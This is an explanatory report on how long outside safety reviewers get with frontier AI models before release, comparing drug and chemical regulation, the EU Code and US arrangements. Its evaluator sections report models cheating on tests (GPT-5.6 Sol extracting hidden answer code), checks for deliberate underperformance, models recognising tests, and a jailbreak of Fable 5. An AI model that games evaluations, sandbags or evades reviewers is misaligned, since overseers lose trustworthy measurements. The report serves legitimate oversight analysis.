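# Time limits on safety review between AI developers and outside reviewers

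## What a time limit on review settles and what it leaves open

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, an outside reviewer may test it and ask for changes. The reviewer can be a regulator, a government testing institute, a private evaluator or any other body independent of the developer. Testing takes time and waiting costs money, so somebody has to decide how long the reviewer gets. A time limit sets that period in advance, by statute, contract or voluntary agreement. Regulators of drugs and chemicals have worked under such limits for decades. Governments and developers are still arguing about whether to set one for AI models and what its terms should be.

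Suppose a developer has finished a model and wants to release it in four weeks. The reviewer suspects that the model could help an unskilled person break into computer networks, and wants eight weeks to find out. A legislator proposes a limit of 30 days. This roughly matches the developer's date, but whether it favors the developer depends on what happens on day 31, which the length of the limit does not determine.

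### What each side stands to lose

During each week of waiting, the developer can't sell the model, customers can't use it, and a rival may release a better one. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to start its GPT-5.6 models with a limited preview for a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed, but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". The wait matters for cyber defenders because a model that finds security holes helps people patch them as well as exploit them. The preview began on 26 June, and *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave 9 July as the date of the wider launch.

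Most of the harm from a hasty release falls on people other than the developer. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled the application, refused to approve it because the clinical evidence was thin and data on long-term toxicity were missing. About a year later health officials abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and thousands of cases eventually appeared worldwide. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports 17 cases in the United States, where the company had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients without FDA's knowledge.

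A dispute after release can also hurt the developer. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models that were already in use, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days.

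The public will blame a reviewer for the harm if it clears a dangerous product, but if it holds back a harmless one, the people who would have benefited may never find out. This gives the reviewer some reason to ask for more time than its tests need. The developer likewise has some reason to insist that fewer tests would do, so neither the four weeks nor the eight is a neutral estimate.

### Gathering evidence, persuading and bargaining

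The reviewer's eight weeks would go to three different activities, and a deadline acts differently on each.

Reviewers gather evidence by running tests and working out the results. If the planned tests would take five weeks and the limit is 30 days, the reviewer can add staff or drop the least informative tests, but the limit doesn't make the model respond any faster. If those changes don't save enough time, more tests go unrun, and what they would have found remains unknown.

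A developer and a reviewer have to persuade each other when they read the same results differently. Say the model breaks into a practice network in three attempts out of twenty. The reviewer takes this as a sign that a skilled attacker would do far better with it. The developer points out that nobody was defending the network. Another month of the same tests may not change either one's mind. They need to exchange reasons, which can take an afternoon or continue indefinitely, and a deadline can make them write their reasons down without making them agree. FDA confines this kind of argument to the period before it halts a drug trial. Its staff must try to resolve a concern with the company before ordering the halt, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. Under FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2023), the internal procedure of its center for biological products, a call that staff offer after the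 halt is for clarifying questions, not new data.

Bargaining is about terms. A mitigation is a change to a model or its release that reduces risk, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a release to vetted customers only. Mitigations cost the developer something, so two sides who agree on every fact can still haggle over how many to adopt. Some of the delay here is tactical, with each side waiting for the other to give way, and a deadline can cut that kind of delay without destroying any information. (Economists have studied bargaining against a deadline in formal models and in experiments.)

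Real reviews combine testing with agreeing on terms. To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained new classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier AI models, then stress-tested the classifiers. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic claims they block the techniques at issue 99.9% of the time and expects them to flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Meanwhile, the government let a select group of approved organizations back onto Mythos 5 first, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The review therefore included both testing and an agreement on terms with drawbacks for ordinary users. We can't tell how much of the 18 days each took, so the total is a poor guide to how long the next review should take.

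### The parts of a time limit

A working time limit has to specify several things besides the number of days. The US law on new chemicals, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers, covers all of them in section 2604 of title 15 of the U.S. Code.

A time limit on review needs a defined starting point. For a new chemical, the review period starts when EPA receives the manufacturer's notice, which must be at least 90 days before production begins. For an AI model, it could start on the day the developer hands over the model or the day the reviewer has everything it asked for. In the opening example, that choice could determine the outcome. If the developer gives access on day 1 and delivers the documents on its safeguards on day 20, a limit that runs from access leaves the reviewer ten days to study them. FDA prevents this problem when a company answers its objections to a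 trial. An incomplete answer does not start FDA's 30-day review period, and the trial stays halted.

Reviewers usually have less time to test, ask questions and reach a finding than the review period allows on paper. If EPA wants to restrict a chemical by order, it must issue the order at least 45 days before the period ends, which is halfway through an unextended review. FDA's biologics staff have 30 days to object to a new trial, but they aim to send requests for more information by day 21, and their recommendation must reach the deciding official at least two business days before the end. A reviewer with 30 days for an AI model would probably have closer to three weeks to test it.

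EPA can extend the review period for good cause, by no more than 90 days in total, and must publish its reasons, which a court can review. A reviewer may also be able to suspend the period, usually while it waits for information from the developer. Unlike extensions, suspensions may have no cap on their total length, so a 30-day limit does not constrain a reviewer who can suspend the period freely. The period can also end early if EPA finds that a chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, and the manufacturer may then start at once.

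A time limit can bind the developer, by barring release before day 30, or the reviewer, by requiring a decision by day 30, or both. Limits also vary in how strictly they bind. Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* distinguishes nonbinding time frames from hard deadlines, and adds that Congress can penalize an agency for missing a hard deadline. The penalty in the chemicals law is mild, because EPA only has to refund the manufacturer's fee, and not even that if the manufacturer withheld required information or unduly delayed the process. The US arrangement for frontier AI models is voluntary and provides for government access for "up to 30 days" before a planned release, according to the executive order as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

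The last part is the expiry default, which is what happens if the period ends without a finding or an agreement. A release default lets the developer release the product, while a hold default keeps it unreleased until the reviewer decides. The chemicals law has a hold default. If the EPA is late, it refunds the fee but must still make a decision, and the manufacturer may not start until it does.

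### The same 30 days under opposite defaults

Suppose the reviewer would accept a filter in place of its remaining tests. The filter would turn away some paying customers and cost the developer about two weeks of sales. The developer's decision now depends on its disagreement payoff, which is what a party gets if the two sides reach no agreement.

| | Release default | Hold default |
| --- | --- | --- |
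| Day 30 comes with no agreement | The model goes out without the filter and with tests unrun | The model waits until the reviewer finishes, around day 56 |
| Developer's loss from not agreeing | No lost sales | Nearly four weeks of sales |
| Developer's answer on the filter | Refuses | Accepts |

The model, the tests and the number of days are the same in both columns. Under the release default, the developer waits at most 30 days. Under the hold default, the 30 days don't limit anything the developer cares about and are closer to a target for the reviewer.

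The table leaves out some things that soften the contrast. A developer that fears lawsuits, bad press or tougher rules later may accept a cheap filter even when it could release over the reviewer's objection. Under the hold default, a reviewer could extract concessions worth almost four weeks of sales even if the risk didn't justify them.

If FDA doesn't respond within 30 days, a drug trial may begin or must stay stopped, depending on whether FDA has already halted it. A company that wants to test a new drug in people may begin 30 days after FDA receives its application, unless FDA orders a halt, known as a clinical hold. If FDA does order one, the company can send a complete response to the objections, and FDA again has 30 days to answer. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998) says that the company may not proceed until FDA has told it that the hold is over,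 even if the 30 days have passed.

The release default in that scheme favors companies less than it seems to, because FDA can stop a trial with a phone call or an email on the last day. It can do so even if its only reason is that the application contains too little information to assess the risks. One commenter on the rules wanted FDA to delay most holds until the company had exhausted its appeals. FDA replied that its hold procedures fit a process that "gives reviewers little time to decide".

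OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) includes a release default but gives the reviewer no power to object. If CAISI did not finish a mandatory evaluation in time, the developer could deploy without penalty, and even a finished evaluation could only recommend mitigations. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An understaffed reviewer with the power to object could still use it, but without that power, the developer can release the model before the reviewer finishes evaluating it.

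At least twice, Congress has replaced a rule that let a product go ahead when the review period ended with one that held it until the agency decided. Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect after 60 days unless FDA intervened, so if the agency had done nothing about thalidomide, the company could have sold it from mid-November 1960. The 1962 amendments required an affirmative decision instead. For chemicals, the U.S. Code (2011) still required only 90 days' notice. When EPA had too little information about a chemical, it typically dropped it from further review and manufacture could start, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2016), an advocacy group that welcomed the 2016 reform. That reform required EPA to make a finding. EPA (2016) reported that it needed several weeks to add staff and set up new procedures, with the 90-day clock already running on several hundred submissions.

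### The case for a limit and the case against

The simplest argument for a time limit is that review may otherwise never end. Wu (2025) cites a federal appeals court that said delay "saps the public confidence" in an agency and leaves companies to plan around decisions that may or may not come. AI developers made the same complaint about planning in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI liked case-by-case review, and quoted Anthropic's call for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A known end date would help developers schedule launches and help reviewers line up testers.

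Supporters also expect a deadline to force a decision from a reviewer who would otherwise keep asking for more tests. The record of US agencies gives this limited support. Gersen, in *Deadlines in administrative law*, found that deadlines speed agencies up, but only modestly. Sylvester (2024) cites data showing that federal agencies missed over 1,400 of the deadlines Congress set between 1995 and 2014, more than half of the total. These findings cover agency action in general, so they are better evidence about deadlines with weak consequences than about a release default, which allows the product to be released the same day the reviewer misses the deadline.

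Opponents worry most about rushed findings. Gersen lists two possible side effects of deadlines: lower-quality decisions, and agencies moving staff from work without a deadline to work with one. An AI reviewer under a 30-day limit might meet it by neglecting models already in use, and counts of late reviews would not capture that harm.

The other worry is that a time limit gives whichever side benefits from its expiry a reason to stall. A developer can answer questions slowly if the product will be released by default when time runs out, and a reviewer who dislikes the product can stall if it will be held. Rules on complete submissions and withheld refunds are meant to discourage stalling by developers, while binding deadlines for reviewers are meant to keep them from doing the same.

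If time limits rush reviewers into mistakes, products they clear in the last days before a deadline should cause more problems later than products they clear with time to spare. If limits only cut needless delay, the two groups should cause about as many problems as each other.

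## How much time outside evaluators get before a model is released

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on third-party assessment of AI companies, outside evaluators have only rarely had access to a model more than a few weeks before launch. Developers follow no common schedule, and each decides when to give evaluators access. As a result, it is often hard to find out how long a review lasted, and therefore whether rushed reviews miss more.

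### The periods on record

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the nonprofit's safety index of AI companies. It lists the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had to each model before release, based largely on the companies' answers to a survey. This was two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok-4. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

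These figures are upper limits. OpenAI named nine outside testers of GPT-5. None had more than three weeks, and some may have had only days. The nine included CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as well as two private evaluators: METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their evaluators, so outsiders can't check these two companies' figures against an evaluator's own account.

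Anthropic's evaluators had less time in 2025. UK AISI got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September of that year. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give one week as the access period for outside evaluators of both that model and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. (A footnote in the same paper has "less than a week" for UK AISI and Apollo.)

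METR writes its own reports, which vary in what they disclose about time. In November 2025, METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and published a dated log. Its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) lists each kind of access METR had, but not for how long. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quoted METR's complaint about the schedule for o3, OpenAI's April 2025 model.

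| Model | Evaluator | Time with the model | Kind of access | Evaluator's caveat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | Not disclosed | Final version and a "railfree" one, with raw reasoning | None about time; the model's cheating made the result unreliable |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | METR | Two weeks | Early and final versions, with visible reasoning | Could not finish an exact comparison of test set-ups |
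| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI, Apollo | One week or slightly less | Early snapshot | None about time; Apollo worried that the model recognized tests |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Nine, including METR, Apollo, UK AISI and CAISI | Two to three weeks at most | Versions with and without filters and refusal training | None in the institute's table |
| Grok-4 (2025) | Unnamed | More than five weeks at most | Version without filters or refusal training | None in the institute's table |
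| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed | Three to five weeks at most | Version with filters off | None in the institute's table |
| o3 (2025) | METR | "A relatively short time" | Tests with simple set-ups only | Expected higher scores with more effort |

The longest periods in the table come from companies that did not say who did the testing. All the publicly known periods for named evaluators are three weeks or less.

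### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's published log shows that an evaluator may spend little of a two-week period testing the version that matters. On 4 November METR received an early checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development. On 5 November it could also read the model's reasoning, though over a connection that let OpenAI keep copies of the tests. That day METR also sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether training had given the model any reason to hide its abilities.

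METR received a newer checkpoint on 7 November. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November, and METR learned the next day that this checkpoint was the final one. On 12 November, METR learned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

That left two days between the bug notice and the first draft. The results in the published report date from after the notice unless they clearly concern an early checkpoint, and METR may have gathered some of the later ones while OpenAI was reading the draft. A time limit that ran from first access would have counted all the time since 4 November as testing time, while one that ran from delivery of a stable final version would have started more than a week later.

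After getting access, the next step is elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of the model. An evaluator connects the model to a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps, and then tries different scaffolds, instructions and budgets to see whether scores rise. METR let Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and a simpler one both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, but the comparison was rough because METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks, for what it called infrastructure reasons.

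METR then had the model attempt software tasks for which it already had estimates of how long a skilled person would take. It fitted a curve to the success rates and used it to estimate the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. For Codex-Max this was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. An evaluator can finish the attempts sooner by buying more computing power to run them in parallel.

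Reading the transcripts is harder to speed up, and it can change the result substantially. METR had another model, GPT-5, screen 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and METR's staff read those and judged that the model under evaluation had cheated in 14. Counting the 14 as failures cut the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to roughly 2 hours 45 minutes. Staff also read many failed runs and found seven faulty tasks. Removing those tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. None of these changes altered METR's judgment that the model posed a low risk of the kinds it had studied.

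METR also looked for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, partly by hand, and found no such signs. It called the sample very limited and drew no confident conclusion. It hoped to analyze the reasoning from all of its main runs in future evaluations.

In the last step, the evaluators write their report and the developer checks the draft. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would look only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. The check takes up days at the end of the evaluation period, when evaluators could otherwise still add late results.

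### What evaluators drop when time is short

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given one to three weeks can usually find only the obvious weaknesses. They rely on public benchmarks, known prompting tricks and whatever tests they already have. They seldom have time to design new tests or adapt old ones, build a scaffold that suits the model, or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. So time pressure mostly reduces elicitation and checking, while evaluators still run the standard tasks.

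If evaluators cut elicitation short and never test a model with its best scaffold, it will look weaker than it is, and they may miss a dangerous ability. Cutting the time spent reading transcripts can make the model look stronger than it is, because undetected cheating counts as success. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect longer evaluation periods to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms.

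Their comparison assumes that staffing stays the same, although a developer in a hurry could pay for a larger team to recover some of the lost work. It also rests on published practice, earlier research and expert discussion, not on a trial in which evaluators test the same model for one week and then for six. They concede that longer testing has a drawback too. If the developer keeps changing the model during a month of testing, the evaluator may describe a version that differs from the one on sale.

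METR thought that more work on its evaluation of o3 would have changed the scores. It had tested the model only with simple scaffolds and wrote, as quoted by TechCrunch, "We expect higher performance [on benchmarks] is possible with more elicitation effort." We can't tell from this forecast how much higher the scores would have been or whether anyone would have made a different decision about release. *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, published by All Global News, clarifies that METR did not mean it had less time for o3 than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model.

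Evaluators' limited staff time also shortens some reviews. In a later evaluation of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, METR spent roughly one workday eliciting each model's abilities and warned that much better scaffolds might exist. Those models were already free for anyone to download, so no developer was waiting to launch them. A longer period before release would not help an evaluator that can spare only a day of staff time.

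GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it discarded those runs, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. An extra week of runs on the same tasks would have produced more cheating to classify. METR would have needed tasks that are harder to cheat on, which an evaluator can build before a model arrives.

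To answer some questions, evaluators need deeper access rather than more time. METR worried that later models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to avoid detection. It wrote that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't determine whether this has happened, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### The 2025 reports that OpenAI had shortened its testing

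In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), and its claim covered both OpenAI's staff and outside groups. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* added that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change "reckless".

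A former technical employee objected that testers worked on checkpoints that OpenAI then developed further, so the public got a version nobody had examined. Critics also asked about fine-tuning tests, in which a tester trains the model further on specialized material to see what someone determined to misuse it could get it to do. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentioned a result from such a test only for the older GPT-4o.

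OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard requires fine-tuning and that the company follows best practices and documents them.

One case from two months earlier fits the critics' account. In February 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release. OpenAI's point about automation is fair, but automation mainly reduces the time spent running tasks. In the Codex-Max evaluation, METR spent much of the time waiting for a final version and for answers, and people still had to read the transcripts that an automated screen had flagged.

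Public figures for later OpenAI models show that outside evaluators got more than a few days but far less than six months. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and selected results of its own. The Future of Life Institute adds that they also got the final launch candidates, so the complaint about checkpoints doesn't apply to that model. The longest access was two to three weeks. That autumn, METR had two weeks with Codex-Max. These figures cover only outside evaluators, so they don't show whether OpenAI's own testers also got more time. They also don't establish a trend, because METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't say how long METR had access.

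### Twenty business days in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names a figure. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risks, such as help with large cyberattacks or biological weapons. Signatories must let qualified outside evaluators test such a model unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed, or an early search found no qualified evaluator.

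Under the Code, both internal and outside evaluators must get enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyze the results. The time needed depends on the risk and on how new the method is. The Code gives the example of at least 20 business days, which it says "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Charnock and colleagues call this a requirement at one point, but the Code presents it only as an example, and a developer that allows less time can argue that its case is an exception.

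Of these five models, only Grok-4 clearly had an outside evaluator who got at least 20 business days (four working weeks). Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had one too. No tester of GPT-5 had more than 15 business days, METR had about 10 for Codex-Max, and the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about five. A short period is not by itself a breach, because an evaluator who reuses a familiar test suite has less to design and debug. But these periods are short enough that a developer would have to explain them if asked.

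The AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing such models, can ask how much time outside evaluators had, and may learn figures that are missing from the public record. Each signatory must give it a Model Report on the risks it found and why it considers them acceptable. Unless the evaluators send the information to the Office themselves, the report must also describe the access and other resources they received, which would naturally include time. It must include any available reports by those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

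The Office may learn them late, however, because Measure 7.7 of the Code lets the developer deliver the Model Report as late as the day the model goes on the market. The developer may take up to 15 more business days if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report without delay. The full account of the testing can therefore reach the Office three weeks after customers start using the model. The developer must confirm its general framework for managing risk earlier, at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and send it to the Office within five business days of confirming it.

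Measure 7.7 does not require a developer to wait for the Office's answer before releasing a model. It sets no period for the Office to approve or object, so the Office's silence has no legal effect under the measure, and there is neither a release default nor a hold default. The extra 15 days depend on the Office's opinion of the developer, but the measure sets no deadline for the Office to form one. Silence also does not certify anything, and even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. According to the law firm BCLP, the Commission will focus its enforcement on monitoring whether signatories adhere to the Code.

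The Code's limit therefore works before release, by setting out how long a developer should give its evaluators. It is weak when a developer gives them only a week and reports this on launch day, because the Office can then no longer ask for more testing before release. Anthropic has proposed that US law treat giving evaluators too little time as a violation in itself.

### What the CAISI agreements leave open

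The US government's access to unreleased models began in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute's parent agency, NIST, announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would get access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda were not legally binding.

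On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic continued to take part under updated memoranda. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, that officials from across government may take part, and that some of the testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models.

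Neither announcement says how long before launch a developer must hand over a model, when CAISI must report, or whether the developer has to wait for its findings. The agreements may contain schedules that NIST chose not to publish. Its 2026 announcement stresses that the drafters wanted flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI, which may be why it doesn't specify a number of days. A fixed period could be too long for a minor update and too short for a model that cheats on the tests.

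But if the agreements do leave the review period open, the developer sets it by choosing a launch date. Participation is voluntary, and CAISI had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give it that standing, but none had passed. A developer that released a model while CAISI was still testing it would risk the government's displeasure, and probably some bad press, but no penalty under such an agreement. In practice this resembles a release default with no minimum review period.

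The count of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because NIST does not break it down. It could cover month-long studies, two-day checks of small updates, or a mixture. Knowing that CAISI gets access to models without safeguards does not help much either, because that access is more useful to an evaluator who has time to work on the model. The US figure of up to 30 days comes from a separate document, Executive Order 14409.

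## The United States government's 30-day preview of frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, twelve days after calling off the signing of an earlier draft. The draft would have given the federal government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before launch, but the signed order gives it up to 30. The 30-day limit seems to have come from lobbying rather than from any estimate of how long the tests take.

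### How 90 days became 30

The administration mostly left AI developers alone until Anthropic announced Mythos. In April 2026, a preview of the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's makers don't know about) in major operating systems and browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order that spring, and an early draft would have made review mandatory.

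By May the planned review was voluntary, and the argument was about its length. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, reported that one version allowed up to 90 days before launch, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. The New York Times reported a different version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), in which developers would provide their models between 14 and 90 days before public release. That version would give testers at least two weeks with any model a developer submits. The "up to 90 days" version had no minimum, and neither does the signed order.

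The White House had invited technology executives to a signing on 21 May. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, each spoke with the president between the night of 20 May and the next morning. Görgen (2026) reports these conversations in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, citing the Washington Post. Trump then postponed the event. He told reporters that the order could have been "a blocker" and that he didn't want to endanger the country's lead over China.

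The callers argued that even a voluntary 90-day period would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), which draws on Semafor's reporting. Tech Times describes the 30 days as a compromise between the about two weeks that industry executives wanted and the 90 days that national security officials sought. But the industry was divided, and OpenAI supported the original order.

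Much of this story comes from unnamed sources. A source told Axios that Sacks and an official at the National Economic Council had secured the shorter period, the voluntary framework and the language against mandatory licensing. But the leaked draft that Görgen describes was already voluntary and contained that language. Sacks may have won those two points earlier, when officials were still considering a mandatory version. The number of days is the only one of the three that the last-minute calls could have changed.

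The length of the preview matters even though it is voluntary, because it still creates an expectation. The law firm Jenner & Block advised its clients that developers who decline testing could face criticism if a model later harms national security (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). A developer that gave the government 90 days while a rival gave it none would also lose three months of sales. Fortune (2026) suggested that a longer period might have looked too burdensome for such a competitive industry.

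Fourteen days give testers ten working days, about what METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Thirty days give them 20 to 22, which is close to the EU Code's example of at least 20 and longer than any publicly known period for a named outside evaluator. Ninety days would have given them more than 60. The EU figure is an example of a minimum, but the American figure is a maximum, so a developer that gives the government three days stays within it.

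### What section 3 provides

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the full text of the order. Section 3, which contains the preview, gave a group of agencies 60 days to do two things.

The agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Because the test covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

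They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

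Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, which normally happens before the public launch. Some press reports described this less precisely as a 30-day review before public release. The order doesn't say how long the partners' stage should last, so if a developer gave the government access on 1 September and the partners access on 1 October, the public launch could follow on 2 October or in December.

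| Part of a time limit | What section 3 provides |
| --- | --- |
| Start | Whenever the developer gives access |
| Length | Up to 30 days, with no minimum |
| End | The developer's planned release to other trusted partners |
| Extending the period or stopping the clock | No provision |
| Reviewer's duty | None to report a finding, by day 30 or later |
| Expiry default | None |

The order sets no deadline for the NSA director's determination either. The threshold is secret, so a developer can't work out alone whether its model is covered. If it waits for the determination before starting the preview, it may wait longer than the preview would take. It can avoid this delay by handing over the model when it asks whether the model is covered, though some developers will be reluctant to give an intelligence agency a model that may turn out not to be.

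Section 3 also leaves open which agency does the testing, since it gives access to "the Federal Government" as a whole. The leaked May draft had assigned classified evaluations to the NSA, and the Washington Post reported that intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should control them. CAISI, which is part of Commerce, already tests models under its own agreements. If the NSA and CAISI tested the same model in turn, each might get two weeks of the 30 days.

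### What expiry means in law

The developer may release the model to its partners from day 1, whether or not the government has finished its review, so nothing changes when the 30 days end. The default for drug trials is stricter, because the company must at least wait out the 30 days. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the planned framework to FDA three weeks before the May draft collapsed, but the signed order gives the government none of FDA's power to object. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the framework provides no authority to approve or block a launch.

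Developers can't enforce the limit in court either, because under section 5 the order creates no enforceable rights against the United States. If officials asked a developer to wait 45 days, it could refuse, but it couldn't sue them for exceeding 30.

Section 3 also provides that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but the clause does not ban one, and section 5 preserves whatever powers other laws give them. The government used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

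### A hold with no announced end

Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the public in the second week of June. It had restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of users because of the model's hacking ability. On 12 June the company received an export control directive that led it to switch both models off for everyone. The directive's ban on foreign nationals covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described them as an escalation in the use of export controls.

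According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a prompt that got around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an incentive to downplay the problem, and the government did not publish its own evidence alongside the directive.

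More testing before launch might not have prevented this. In the weeks before the release, the US government, UK AISI, several private groups and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said at launch that narrower jailbreaks probably existed, since no developer knows how to prevent them all. The two sides seem to have disagreed mainly about whether one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that applying that standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

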